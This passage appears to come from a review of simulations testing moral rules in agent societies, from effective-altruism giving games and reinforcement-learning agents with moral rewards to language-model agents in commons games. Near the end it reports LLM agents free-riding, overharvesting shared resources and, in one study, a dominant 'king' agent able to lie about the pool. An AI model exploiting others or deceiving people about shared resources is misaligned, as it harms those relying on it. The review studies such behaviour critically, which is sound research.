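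By this arithmetic, fixed-share givers should end up richer than effective altruists only if they give away less than about 36%. The fairest comparison is with those who give half, because an effective altruist also gives away half its tokens on average. The effective altruist should end up richer, by 3.5 to 2.75 before gifts from others, but the paper reports the opposite. Luck could reverse the order in a single run of eight rounds, but could hardly do so in the average of 100 runs.

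Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the rules. In a mixed society with tithing agents, total wealth was reportedly higher when effective altruists gave only if a passed token was worth at least twice as much as a kept one. But total wealth is always largest when agents pass every token that is worth more to the partner. The program may differ from the published description, or the charts may rest on a few unusual draws. Either way, the claim that effective altruists lose to equally generous fixed-share givers needs replication before anyone relies on it.

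Even if the result held, it would not show that the utilitarian rule had failed by its own standard, because the mixed comparison, like Axelrod's tournaments, ranks each type only by its own payoffs. Whoever its partner is, an effective altruist produces an average of 7 points per token, counting points that go to anyone, while a fixed-share giver produces 5.5. Replacing any fixed-share giver with an effective altruist therefore raises the expected total in both mixed and uniform populations.

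The finding about inequality is sounder, but it assumes that a point is worth the same to rich and poor. Whenever passed tokens are worth more than kept ones, a simulated effective altruist with 10 tokens gives them all to a partner who has 90. Real effective altruists give to the poor mainly because money does more good for them. Kopczewski and Okhrimenko themselves cite the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that a luxury such as lipstick matters less than someone else's food.

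Suppose instead that a person's welfare is the square root of their points. An agent has 90 tokens and its partner has 10. Each token is worth 6 points if kept and 5 if passed. If both keep everything, the agent has 540 points, its partner has 60, and their combined welfare is 31.0. If the agent passes 40 tokens, it has 300 points and its partner has 260. Their total falls by 40 points, but their combined welfare rises to 33.4. A utilitarian would make the gift, while the study's effective altruist would keep everything. Kopczewski and Okhrimenko acknowledge that utilitarianism owes its egalitarian reputation to this kind of assumption about welfare, and say they are criticising only the pursuit of efficiency, not effective altruism as a whole.

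Their broader case for fixed-share giving is that it is resilient. They argue that customs like tithing developed through a long process of social selection and should cope with uncertainty better than a deliberately designed scheme. Religious communities have kept such customs going for centuries without a central planner. They also argue that actual communities should be even more resilient than the simulated ones, because real people can adapt their habits.

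This may be true of tithing, but the simulation does not test it. Nothing in it disrupts the society, and no agent dies, learns or copies a neighbour. The results could bear on resilience if selection gradually reduced the number of agents following the poorer types. Tithing agents would then displace effective altruists, but agents that gave nothing would displace the tithing agents, as defectors displace cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. The average would fall to 5.5 points per token, and a rule of duty would be no safer than a utilitarian one.

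Uncertainty is a better argument, and the model could test it. Kopczewski and Okhrimenko give the example of malaria nets that people used for fishing, which damaged the environment. Their simulated effective altruists never face this problem because they always know what a passed token is worth. If they sometimes misjudged which value was higher, their tokens would produce an average of 7 points when they were right and 4 when they were wrong. At 75% accuracy the average would be 6.25, still above the fixed-share givers' 5.5. The two rules would tie if effective altruists were right half the time, so in this game uncertainty favours a fixed share only when they are wrong more often than right.

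## Learning agents rewarded for moral behaviour

The agents in Sugarscape and in the simulations of giving acted on principles that their programmers had fully specified. In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies only a reward, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it. The simplest kind of learner keeps a table that estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. After every move, it shifts the estimate for that action a little towards the sum of the reward it just received and a discounted estimate of the reward still to come. At first it acts mostly at random so that it tries everything, and later it picks the action with the highest estimate. The resulting choice of action for each situation is called its policy.

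A moral reward gives an agent an aim but no instructions. The agent may never discover the behaviour that best serves the aim, or it may collect the reward in a way its designer did not foresee. Its partner is usually learning too, so an action that earns reward early in training may stop earning it later.

### Pairs of moral learners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired six kinds of learner in every combination. One was selfish and learned from its own payoffs. Four learned from the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness rewards, and the sixth got half its reward for equality and half for kindness. Each pair played 10,000 rounds of one game, remembering only the last round, and the researchers ran every pairing 100 times. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken (which they call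 the volunteer's dilemma) and the stag hunt, with the agent's own payoff first:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only partner defects | Only agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents never defected against anyone. The selfish agent always defected. Combining the payoffs with the reported frequencies gives these results per round at the end of training, where "cooperators" means any of those four moral types:

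| Pairing | Behaviour | Total | Equality | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Selfish and cooperator | Selfish agent exploits | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Two selfish agents | Both defect | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Equality and cooperator | Equality agent exploits in 15–20% of runs | About 5.8 | About 0.9 | About 2.6 |
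| Two equality agents | Both defect in half of runs | At most 5 | At most 1 | At most 2.5 |

Much of this follows from the rewards. The kindness agent is rewarded for cooperating, and in all three games the utilitarian agent raises the total payoff by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so neither had anything difficult to learn.

The deontological agent cooperated every time and the selfish agent exploited it in 100% of runs, apparently because of the way the program breaks ties. Against a partner who always defects, the deontological agent's reward is 0 whether it cooperates or defects. All the estimates started at 0, so the two moves stayed tied. If the program had chosen defection in a tie, the same moral reward would have produced tit-for-tat.

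Selfish agents exploited cooperators less often in the other two games, in 56–57% of runs in chicken and at most 43% in the stag hunt. Tennant and colleagues attribute the difference between these two games to their motives, since the stag hunt removes greed. But a selfish agent whose partner always cooperates should defect every time in chicken, where that brings 5 points instead of 4, and never in the stag hunt, where it brings 4 instead of 5. The observed rates were far from both predictions, possibly because of how training starts. While both agents still move at random, cooperating and defecting each bring an average of 3 points in both games, so a selfish agent has no early evidence about which is better. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings an average of 3 points and cooperating brings 2 from the start.

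The equality agent also learned slowly. Pairs of equality agents ended in mutual defection in 40% of runs in chicken and 48% in the stag hunt, and across the three games they achieved less equality than the moral agents whose rewards ignored it. At 10,000 rounds, the equality agent sometimes exploited kind partners, but with longer training it gradually became fully cooperative, so conclusions about its behaviour depend on when the experiment stops.

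In the experiments, an agent rewarded for both equality and kindness was as gullible as a purely kind one unless equality had a very high weight. Only then did it defend itself. Suppose equality has a share *β* of the weight and kindness has the rest. Against a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 0.4*β* + (1 − *β*) and defecting is worth *β*, so the agent keeps cooperating until equality has more than 62.5% of the weight.

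### Sixteen agents who choose their partners

In their 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues moved from pairs to populations of 16, with one type holding half the places. They added four antisocial types, such as an "anti-utilitarian" agent rewarded for low totals and an aggressive one rewarded for defecting. In each episode, every agent looked at everyone's last move, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Small neural networks replaced the tables, and each population ran 20 times. With prosocial majorities, the results by the end were roughly as follows:

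| Majority type | Cooperation in the population | Selfish agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 70% | Cooperation falls to 10% in the second half |
| Kindness | 70% | Mostly defects |
| Deontological | 60% | Mostly defects |
| Equality | Lower and unstable | Cooperates nearly 40% of the time |

The 70% figure mostly reflects the make-up of the population. When utilitarians or kind agents are in the majority, 10 of the 16 agents have a reward that leads them to cooperate almost always, which accounts for about 63 percentage points. The other agents hardly changed their behaviour.

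Only the equality majority had a lasting effect on the selfish agent. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own cooperation rate of about 40%. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a selfish agent earns one point more by defecting whatever its partner does, so cooperating must bring it some later benefit. An equality agent gets its full reward when it matches its partner's move, so it has reason to cooperate with agents that have just cooperated and to defect against the rest. If it learned to do so, it would have treated the selfish agent much as tit-for-tat does. Utilitarian and kind agents cooperate regardless, so a selfish agent gains nothing from them by cooperating except more invitations to play. The study did not test this explanation separately.

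The equality majority steered the selfish agent but cooperated less than the other prosocial majorities. Its payoff equality never exceeded 0.7, and mutual defection contributed as much to that equality as mutual cooperation did. But its agents seldom exploited one another, so the lower of the two payoffs in each game was high, as it was with utilitarian or kind majorities, where it averaged about 1.5. In all the other populations it was between 0.5 and 1.

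Partner choice had been expected to help because, as Tennant and colleagues recount, an earlier experiment found that letting purely selfish agents choose their partners was enough to make them cooperate. Every selfish agent prefers a cooperative partner, so each has to appear cooperative itself. Some moral types have other preferences. Deontological agents, for example, picked aggressive partners, which defected against them and earned especially high payoffs.

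The program's use of random moves helps to explain this choice. To keep agents exploring, it made each one act at random in 5% of games, so even a fully cooperative agent defected by accident about once in 40 games. A deontological agent lost 5 points of moral reward for such an accident if its partner had last cooperated, an average of 0.125 per game with such partners, but lost nothing if its partner had last defected. Because the rule penalised only defection against cooperators, it gave agents a small but steady reason to avoid them. A deontological agent that was rewarded for meeting trustworthy partners, or that never defected by accident, might have chosen quite differently.

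Partner choice also led agents to behave in other ways that their rewards alone would not suggest. Kind agents defected increasingly often for a long period, because early in training defectors were chosen more often, and playing more games gave them more chances to earn the reward for kindness. They returned to near-complete cooperation once many others had learned to avoid defectors. Agents rewarded for betraying cooperators never defected all the time, probably because cooperating sometimes got them chosen more often.

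### Apples, waste and fines

An agent can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by choosing one of two moves. In Cleanup, agents cooperate by cleaning a river, and in Harvest, by leaving apples unpicked. Agents in both games also have to learn to walk, turn and collect apples while seeing only the 15 by 15 cells around them, and the consequences of selfishness come long after the act. Each episode of Cleanup starts with the river just too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody can eat until someone cleans. Agents in both games can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

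Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues added one of two egalitarian motives to the agents' reward for apples, either a dislike of having more than others ("guilt") or a dislike of having less ("envy"). Because agents rarely eat at the same moment, the program compared running totals of rewards that faded over time. It subtracted the penalty at every step, so even a small penalty rate could matter. In a search over settings, the strongest results came from an envy rate of 5 and a guilt rate of 0.05. At that guilt rate, an agent 20 apples ahead of everyone else loses one point per step, the value of one apple.

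Each motive helped mainly in one game. In Cleanup, two agents in each group of five guilty agents came to clean consistently, and the group's total rose well above that of selfish learners. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat. Envy did not help, because an envious agent can fine the agents in the orchard, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

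In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. The best way to reduce guilt depends on where the remaining apples are, which changes constantly, so it gave the agents a noisy learning signal. Envy worked much better, and one envious agent among five was enough to sustain the orchard. At an envy rate of 5, an agent that trails a single rival by 10 apples loses 12.5 points per step, so giving up 1 point to fine that rival is worthwhile. Greedy agents are fined just as they are overharvesting, which teaches them to harvest less.

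When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared in both games. This suggests that the motives helped largely by giving agents immediate feedback about harm that they would otherwise have had to trace back over hundreds of steps. A more far-sighted selfish learner might therefore need less guilt, or none, to learn not to strip the orchard.

Both motives had drawbacks. Every fine in Harvest destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines. Guilt destroys no points, but it worked only when guilty agents made up a large proportion of the group, since others could easily exploit them. In a small test game, envious agents also pressed a button that removed a richer player's uncollected apples, although they gained none themselves. This behaviour illustrates a standard objection to egalitarianism, which is that if equality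 is good in itself, making the rich poorer counts as an improvement even when it helps nobody. Guilty agents, given a similar button, handed over some of their own apples.

### Altruism combined with fairness

Hughes and colleagues' groups contained at most two sorts of agent, the inequity-averse and the selfish. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave members of the same group different social value orientations, a measure from social psychology of how a person weighs their own rewards against other people's. Agents that trained in diverse groups learned policies that performed better and worked in a wider range of situations than agents that trained with others like themselves. According to Tennant and colleagues' summary of the study, groups made up only of altruists collected more in total but shared it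 less equally.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* tries to get the benefits of altruism without that inequality. It appeared in 2026, though it carries the heading of a 2022 conference. An agent in this study values a pair of rewards at

(*α* × own reward^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × other's reward^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*α* is the agent's selfishness, and *ρ* controls how much it dislikes inequality. If *α* is one half, the agent gives both parties equal weight. It then values rewards of 8 and 2 at 5 when *ρ* is 1, the same as rewards of 5 and 5. When *ρ* is one half, it values 8 and 2 at only 4.5, and as *ρ* falls without limit, the value approaches 2, the lower of the two rewards. With equal weights, lowering *ρ* from 1 therefore moves the formula from a utilitarian rule towards maximin. The formula uses rewards from the rest of the game, whereas the inequity-averse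 agents looked at what everyone had already received.

The main test put two agents in a version of Cleanup where each attempt to clean failed half the time. Pairs with the new reward, which gave 30% of the weight to the agent itself, competed with pairs of selfish, utilitarian and inequity-averse learners over 10 runs. Equality and the evenness of cleaning both range from 0 to 1:

| Reward | Total per step | Equality of rewards | Evenness of cleaning |
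|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Altruism with fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the 10 runs with the new reward and in none with the utilitarian one. In the utilitarian pairs, one agent did all the cleaning while the other ate almost everything. Utilitarianism doesn't rule out that division in itself, but the pairs' total was 42% below that of the agents with the new reward, which did about the same amount of cleaning. The utilitarian learners therefore missed a policy that was better by utilitarian standards. A known difficulty with shared rewards is that each agent is also rewarded for its partner's work, so it gets a poor signal about what its own actions contribute.

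In separate runs, more altruism increased total cleaning, while more concern for fairness spread the cleaning and the apples more evenly without increasing total cleaning. Extreme altruism sharply reduced both equality and the evenness of cleaning.

In Harvest, the new agents earned 0.72 per step, against 0.58 for utilitarian, 0.49 for selfish and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. Altruism accounted for most of the gain, because fairness had little effect except at an extreme setting. This comparison is much weaker evidence because it used a single random seed. Inequity-averse agents also earned less than selfish ones, although envy had worked so well in this game for Hughes and colleagues. The groups here had two members instead of five and used a different learning program, and either change could have affected the result.

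The study adds convincing evidence that altruism and fairness serve different functions in Cleanup. It is unclear whether the combination would survive among selfish agents. Every agent in a pair had the same reward, the researchers chose *α* and *ρ* by a separate search for each game, and the agents tended not to punish free riders. Two other papers from 2026 address further limits of such rewards, *Fairness over Equality* for games in which the players' positions are unequal and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* for agents that cannot observe what others receive.

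### Learning norms under a maximin rule

Woodgate and colleagues built RAWL-E, a system that gives agents an extra reward for helping the worst-off and records the habits they acquire. Four agents forage on a grid with 12 berries, losing a little health at each step. They can eat a berry or, if they are healthy enough, throw it to another agent. In one scenario, short agents can see only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others.

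The program stores what each agent does in each kind of situation, and counts a habit as a norm once 90% of the agents share it. Under one norm that emerged, agents with high health and a moderate supply of berries threw one when a neighbour was doing badly. The ordinary learners used for comparison, which received a reward of 0.5 for each berry they threw, also developed throwing norms, but RAWL-E agents applied such norms more often and in a wider range of circumstances.

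Woodgate and colleagues measured well-being as the number of days an agent could survive on its health and its stored berries. Over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps each, the averages were:

| Measure | Allotments: ordinary | Allotments: RAWL-E | Short and tall: ordinary | Short and tall: RAWL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Well-being of the worst-off | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
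| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Berries eaten by the worst-off | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

The gains for the worst-off were large, at 51% with allotments and 32% in the other scenario, and inequality fell by almost half or more in both. But survival improved by less than one step out of 50 with allotments, and the effect was negligible by the usual statistical standard in both scenarios. The increase in berries eaten by the worst-off was also too small to rule out chance. Much of the improvement was therefore in reserves the poorest agents still held when the run was cut short, which might have mattered more in a longer or harsher game.

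The comparison cannot establish that maximin is better than rival rules, because it included none of them. A utilitarian agent would have been the most useful comparison. A berry adds the same amount to well-being whoever holds it, so an agent rewarded only for total well-being would have no direct reason to throw one, and the two rules would have prescribed different behaviour. The experiment also changed two things at once. To stop RAWL-E agents from collecting more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues cut their reward for eating or finding a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 but left the reward for throwing one at 0.5. This made throwing relatively more attractive even without the maximin reward. A third group with the lower rewards and no maximin rule would have separated the two effects.

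### An aim supplied from outside

The effect of a moral reward's size depends on what other rewards the agent receives. Tennant and colleagues got the same overall results with smaller moral rewards, but in their experiments the moral reward replaces the game payoff. An agent with no other source of reward will avoid a penalty of 0.5 as surely as one of 5. If the penalty were added to the game payoff instead, an agent that gained 1 point by betraying a cooperator would still do so at a penalty of 0.5 and would stop only when the penalty exceeded 1, leaving aside any effect on later rounds.

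RAWL-E and the inequity-averse agents combine the two kinds of reward, as would most practical systems, including the language models that researchers have since fine-tuned on moral rewards. For these agents, the weight given to morality relative to apples is part of the moral rule, and the experimenter sets it. Hughes and colleagues' search showed that some strengths of guilt and envy sustain cooperation, but not that a strength chosen for other reasons, such as to match how people actually feel about inequality, would do the same.

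The experimenter also fixes what each agent aims for, so poor results in the game cannot remove that aim. In the population study, deontological agents earned fewer game points than any other type, yet many of them received a high moral reward, especially when playing with each other. They learned from the moral reward, so nothing in training pushed them to change. Under selection for game points, they would have been among the first to disappear. Hughes and colleagues raise the same possibility for their own agents and leave open whether an aversion to inequality could evolve. Answering that would require a second, slower process on top of learning, which selects among the rewards themselves.

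## Language-model societies with assigned moral dispositions

An experimenter can give a large language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, a moral aim by describing it. On each turn, the simulation sends the model a description of one agent's moral disposition, along with the rules, the agent's health, who is nearby and what they have just done. It also sends the agent's notes from earlier turns, which serve as its memory. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as hunting or sharing food, and the simulation works out the consequences and updates the world. The model stays the same throughout, so agents that run on one model differ only in the text they receive.

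Dispositions are easy to write but hard to specify precisely. A reward formula defines exactly what a "utilitarian" agent maximizes, whereas an instruction to help anyone leaves the model to determine how much help to give and how much to give up in doing so.

### A hunter-gatherer world

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, put moral dispositions themselves through selection. They took four types from Peter Singer's idea that moral concern expands outwards from the self:

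- Universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who show the same concern in return.
- Kin-focused agents help their relatives and treat everyone else as a means.
- Selfish agents have children but do not look after them.

None of these types is utilitarian or egalitarian, because none compares totals or shares. The universal type combines unconditional help with a ban on violence, so its results cannot be used to separate the effects of the two.

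The agents live in a world described entirely in text. They lose health at every step and regain it by gathering plants, which is safe, or by hunting animals, which brings more food but can injure the hunter. Hunting together improves the odds. Agents can also give health to one another, send messages, rob and fight. Having a child reduces the parent's health, and a newborn has so little that it usually needs food from a parent. Children inherit their parent's type and no agent changes type, so the mix of types shifts only through births and deaths.

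Each agent keeps notes on every other agent and animal, and checks its plan against its moral type before acting. Zhou and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-5, to identify agents' types from their behaviour, with 89% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 67% when they removed the memory, planning and checking steps. The survival results are meaningful only if the agents followed their instructions, and this is good evidence that they did.

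### Who survived

Every run began with eight agents, two of each type, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini. The baseline had plenty of food, two rounds of talking and sharing before each action, and visible moral types. The other settings made food scarce, cut the two rounds to one, or hid the types. A type scored a point if at least one member was alive at step 80, so several types could score in the same run:

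| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable, and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. The totals fit that order, but the results in individual settings fit it much less well. Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline, where reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. In the two settings where reciprocal agents did best, selfish agents survived in one run in four and kin-focused agents in none.

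Most of these differences are also too small to trust. Reciprocal agents led by three runs to two under scarcity and again with less talk, so a different result in one run would have erased either lead. The evidence looks stronger for universal agents, which survived all four runs with hidden types and four of the eight baseline runs. But if hiding types made no difference, all four hidden-type runs would still be among the eight survivals by chance about one time in seven.

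The kin-focused agents showed the clearest contrast, surviving six of the eight baseline runs but none of the eight runs with scarce food or less talk. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, but such differences are easy to find by searching the results for them.

Zhou and colleagues repeated only the baseline on other models. Kin-focused agents led again, in seven of eight runs on Qwen-3.5 and five of eight on Kimi-K2.5. The study's best-replicated result is therefore the success of agents that help only their own families, which fits poorly with its headline about broad moral concern.

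The design also handicaps the selfish agents. Newborns usually need a parent's food to survive, and selfish parents by definition do not provide it. Kin-focused agents care little more about outsiders than selfish agents do, so much of the gap between the two in the baseline may come from feeding their children.

### Judging others and fighting rivals

Zhou and colleagues propose two mechanisms behind their results. The first is the burden of moral judgment. An agent with a short life has to spend time working out whom to trust, and it may shun an ally by mistake or be shunned itself. Universal agents avoid most of this burden because they cooperate with everyone and do nothing that others could mistake for hostility. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones, much as observers with private opinions come to disagree in models of indirect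 reciprocity.

The survival counts only partly support this account. Reciprocal agents survived in half the runs with hidden types but in only a quarter of the baseline runs, where they could see everyone's type without having to work it out. If the effort of judging others had been the main factor in their survival, hiding the types should have hurt them. Four runs are hardly enough to refute the mechanism, but the evidence for it comes from what the agents wrote and did rather than from who survived.

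Those records also show how the kin-focused agents won the baseline. Universal agents helped them, and so in effect helped to raise their own competitors. The kin-focused agents also joined group hunts but put the surplus into their own families, which could support themselves once they were large enough. With only one round of talk, the kin-focused agents did badly because they wanted a firm commitment from partners before a risky hunt and often did not get one in time.

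The second mechanism is "self-purging", in which selfish agents, when food was scarce, recognised one another as competitors and attacked first. However, killings were rare, and selfish agents survived a quarter of the runs under scarcity, the same share as in the baseline. Another version of the paper, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), presents the cost of judgment as the clearest mechanism and self-purging only as an additional pattern.

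In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues let dispositions spread by imitation instead of inheritance. Eight agents in two groups split restaurant bills equally, so each has an incentive to order the expensive meal and let the others share the cost. The prompts assign four strategies from a mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson. One always cooperates and punishes defectors, one cooperates but never punishes, and one defects until someone punishes it. The fourth, the "moralist", punishes both defectors and agents that fail to punish them.

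After each meal, an agent compares its score with that of another agent chosen at random and may copy that agent's strategy. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−*β* × *d*)), where *d* is the other agent's lead and *β* sets how strongly the lead affects the chance. With *β* at 1, an agent copies 88% of the time when it trails by two points and 12% when it leads by two.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues found that punishment sustained cooperation across different mixes of strategies, as the mathematical model predicts. But the only defecting strategy they list switches permanently to cooperation after one punishment. A strategy that kept defecting whenever the gain exceeded the penalty would have been a harder test.

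### A principle with the answer attached

GovSim, the best-known commons simulation for language models, does not assign moral types to its agents. In its fishery, five agents that run on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. In 2024, *Cooperate or Collapse* reported that even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and that letting the agents talk was key to success.

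One proposed remedy was a "universalization" prompt, based on the question of what would happen if everybody did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) gives its wording, which states that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. The program fills in the amount, so when the lake is full, the agent learns that the limit is 10 tons. An agent indifferent to the moral question could use that number to protect its own future catch. Separating the effect of the number from that of the question would require giving one group only the number and another only the question.

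Curvo and colleagues also found that large models could sustain cooperation with or without the principle, perhaps because the prompt mainly supplies a calculation that stronger models can do without it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested universalization without the hint in a rebuilt version of the fishery. Their Kantian learners, which are not language models, each caught 120 tons over 12 months, exactly the sustainable 10 tons a month. Agents trained in another way also kept the fish from running out, but they averaged 113 tons, shared the catch less equally and took too much 16% of the time. Asking "what if everybody did that?" can thus lead agents to the right catch by trial and error, at least where every agent is sure to act on the same answer.

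### Moral language against payoffs

A prompt can also make the moral stakes clear and leave the agent to weigh them against its own payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) placed models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game, described first in neutral terms and then as business stories. In one story, two companies choose whether to train their products on data that violates users' privacy. If 100 new customers are available each month, the companies get 50 each when both respect privacy. When only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. When both violate it, they get 30 each after a scandal. The other stories concern a contract to report earnings truthfully and the cost of making a cleaning product environmentally safe.

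The models received no explicit goal, and their opponents either always cooperated or always defected. The table shows how much the models cooperated, as a percentage averaged over both games:

| Model | Neutral wording | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
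| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Moral language raised cooperation in every model, by 8 to 48 percentage points. The increase was largest in the contract story, where a defector cheats its partner, and smallest in the privacy story, where the victims are users outside the game. Cooperation was lower when a poor month could put the agent out of business.

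Backmann and colleagues stress that no model behaved morally throughout, but their score counts every refusal to cooperate as immoral, even against an opponent that always defects. An agent that copied its opponent's last move would score only about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's record looks more like imperfect reciprocity than weak morality, because it scored 55.8% and its moves matched its opponent's previous ones 76% of the time, more than any other model's.

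The models' payoffs fell as their cooperation rose, almost by definition, because payoffs were scaled from the worst to the best available reply to the opponent's move, and defecting was always the best reply. The fixed opponents also could not reward good conduct, so the study measures how willing the models were to give up payoffs for a principle. It leaves open whether following the principle would raise their payoffs in a society.

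### Free-riding and reasoning

"Reasoning" models, which OpenAI and others train to work through a problem at length before answering, might be expected to see the benefits of cooperation more clearly. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found the opposite in a public goods game. Seven agents received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and chose how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. Each round they also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Paying one token for a punishment cost the target three. Full cooperation would have brought each agent 52 tokens a round, and universal free-riding 40. The table lists the models by average contribution:

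| Model | Average contribution | Free riders (%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

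A free rider here is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer, and the o1 and o3 models are the reasoning models.

The results for o3-mini complicate the title's claim, because they compare the same model at different reasoning settings. More reasoning raised its average contribution from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens but lowered its payoff. At the high setting, it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have earned if every agent had free-ridden, probably because its agents spent tokens punishing one another. The rest of the table cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models without reasoning differ from the o1 series in many other ways, such as their training data.

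*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) found that reasoning models differ in whether they put themselves or the group first. In its simulation, 225 agents chose among nine districts with room for 50 each. Residents are happiest in a half-full district, but they prefer one that is 60% full (worth 0.9) to one that is 40% full (worth 0.8). An agent that moves from the emptier district to the fuller one gains but makes both districts worse for everyone else. o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put themselves first, though a public message board made them more altruistic. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put the group first even at their own expense.

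DeepSeek-R1 cooperated only 0.7% of the time in Backmann and colleagues' neutral games. Li and colleagues told their agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the whole system's, which may explain much of the difference. This is also a reason to be cautious about assigned dispositions, because writing "selfish" or "universal" into a prompt adds to the tendencies a model already has.

### Unequal power

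Unlike GovSim, which gives every agent the same powers, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives agents unequal powers in a commons with four agents and a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original amount. Taking $3 gives an agent one point but lowers everyone's share of the remainder by three quarters of a point, so the taker gains a net quarter of a point and the other three lose three quarters each.

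In the unequal versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
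|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the 11 models Borah tested, survival fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The individual percentages are rough because each cell had only five runs, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

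GPT-4o-mini's societies with a king collapsed within a round or two, even though the model chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test, so ignorance does not explain the collapses. Across the models, the more the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool ran out. A model's cooperation among equals poorly predicted how it would behave with power over others. Most simulations of moral rules do not test behavior under unequal power, because they give every agent the same available actions.

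### Laws that the agents write

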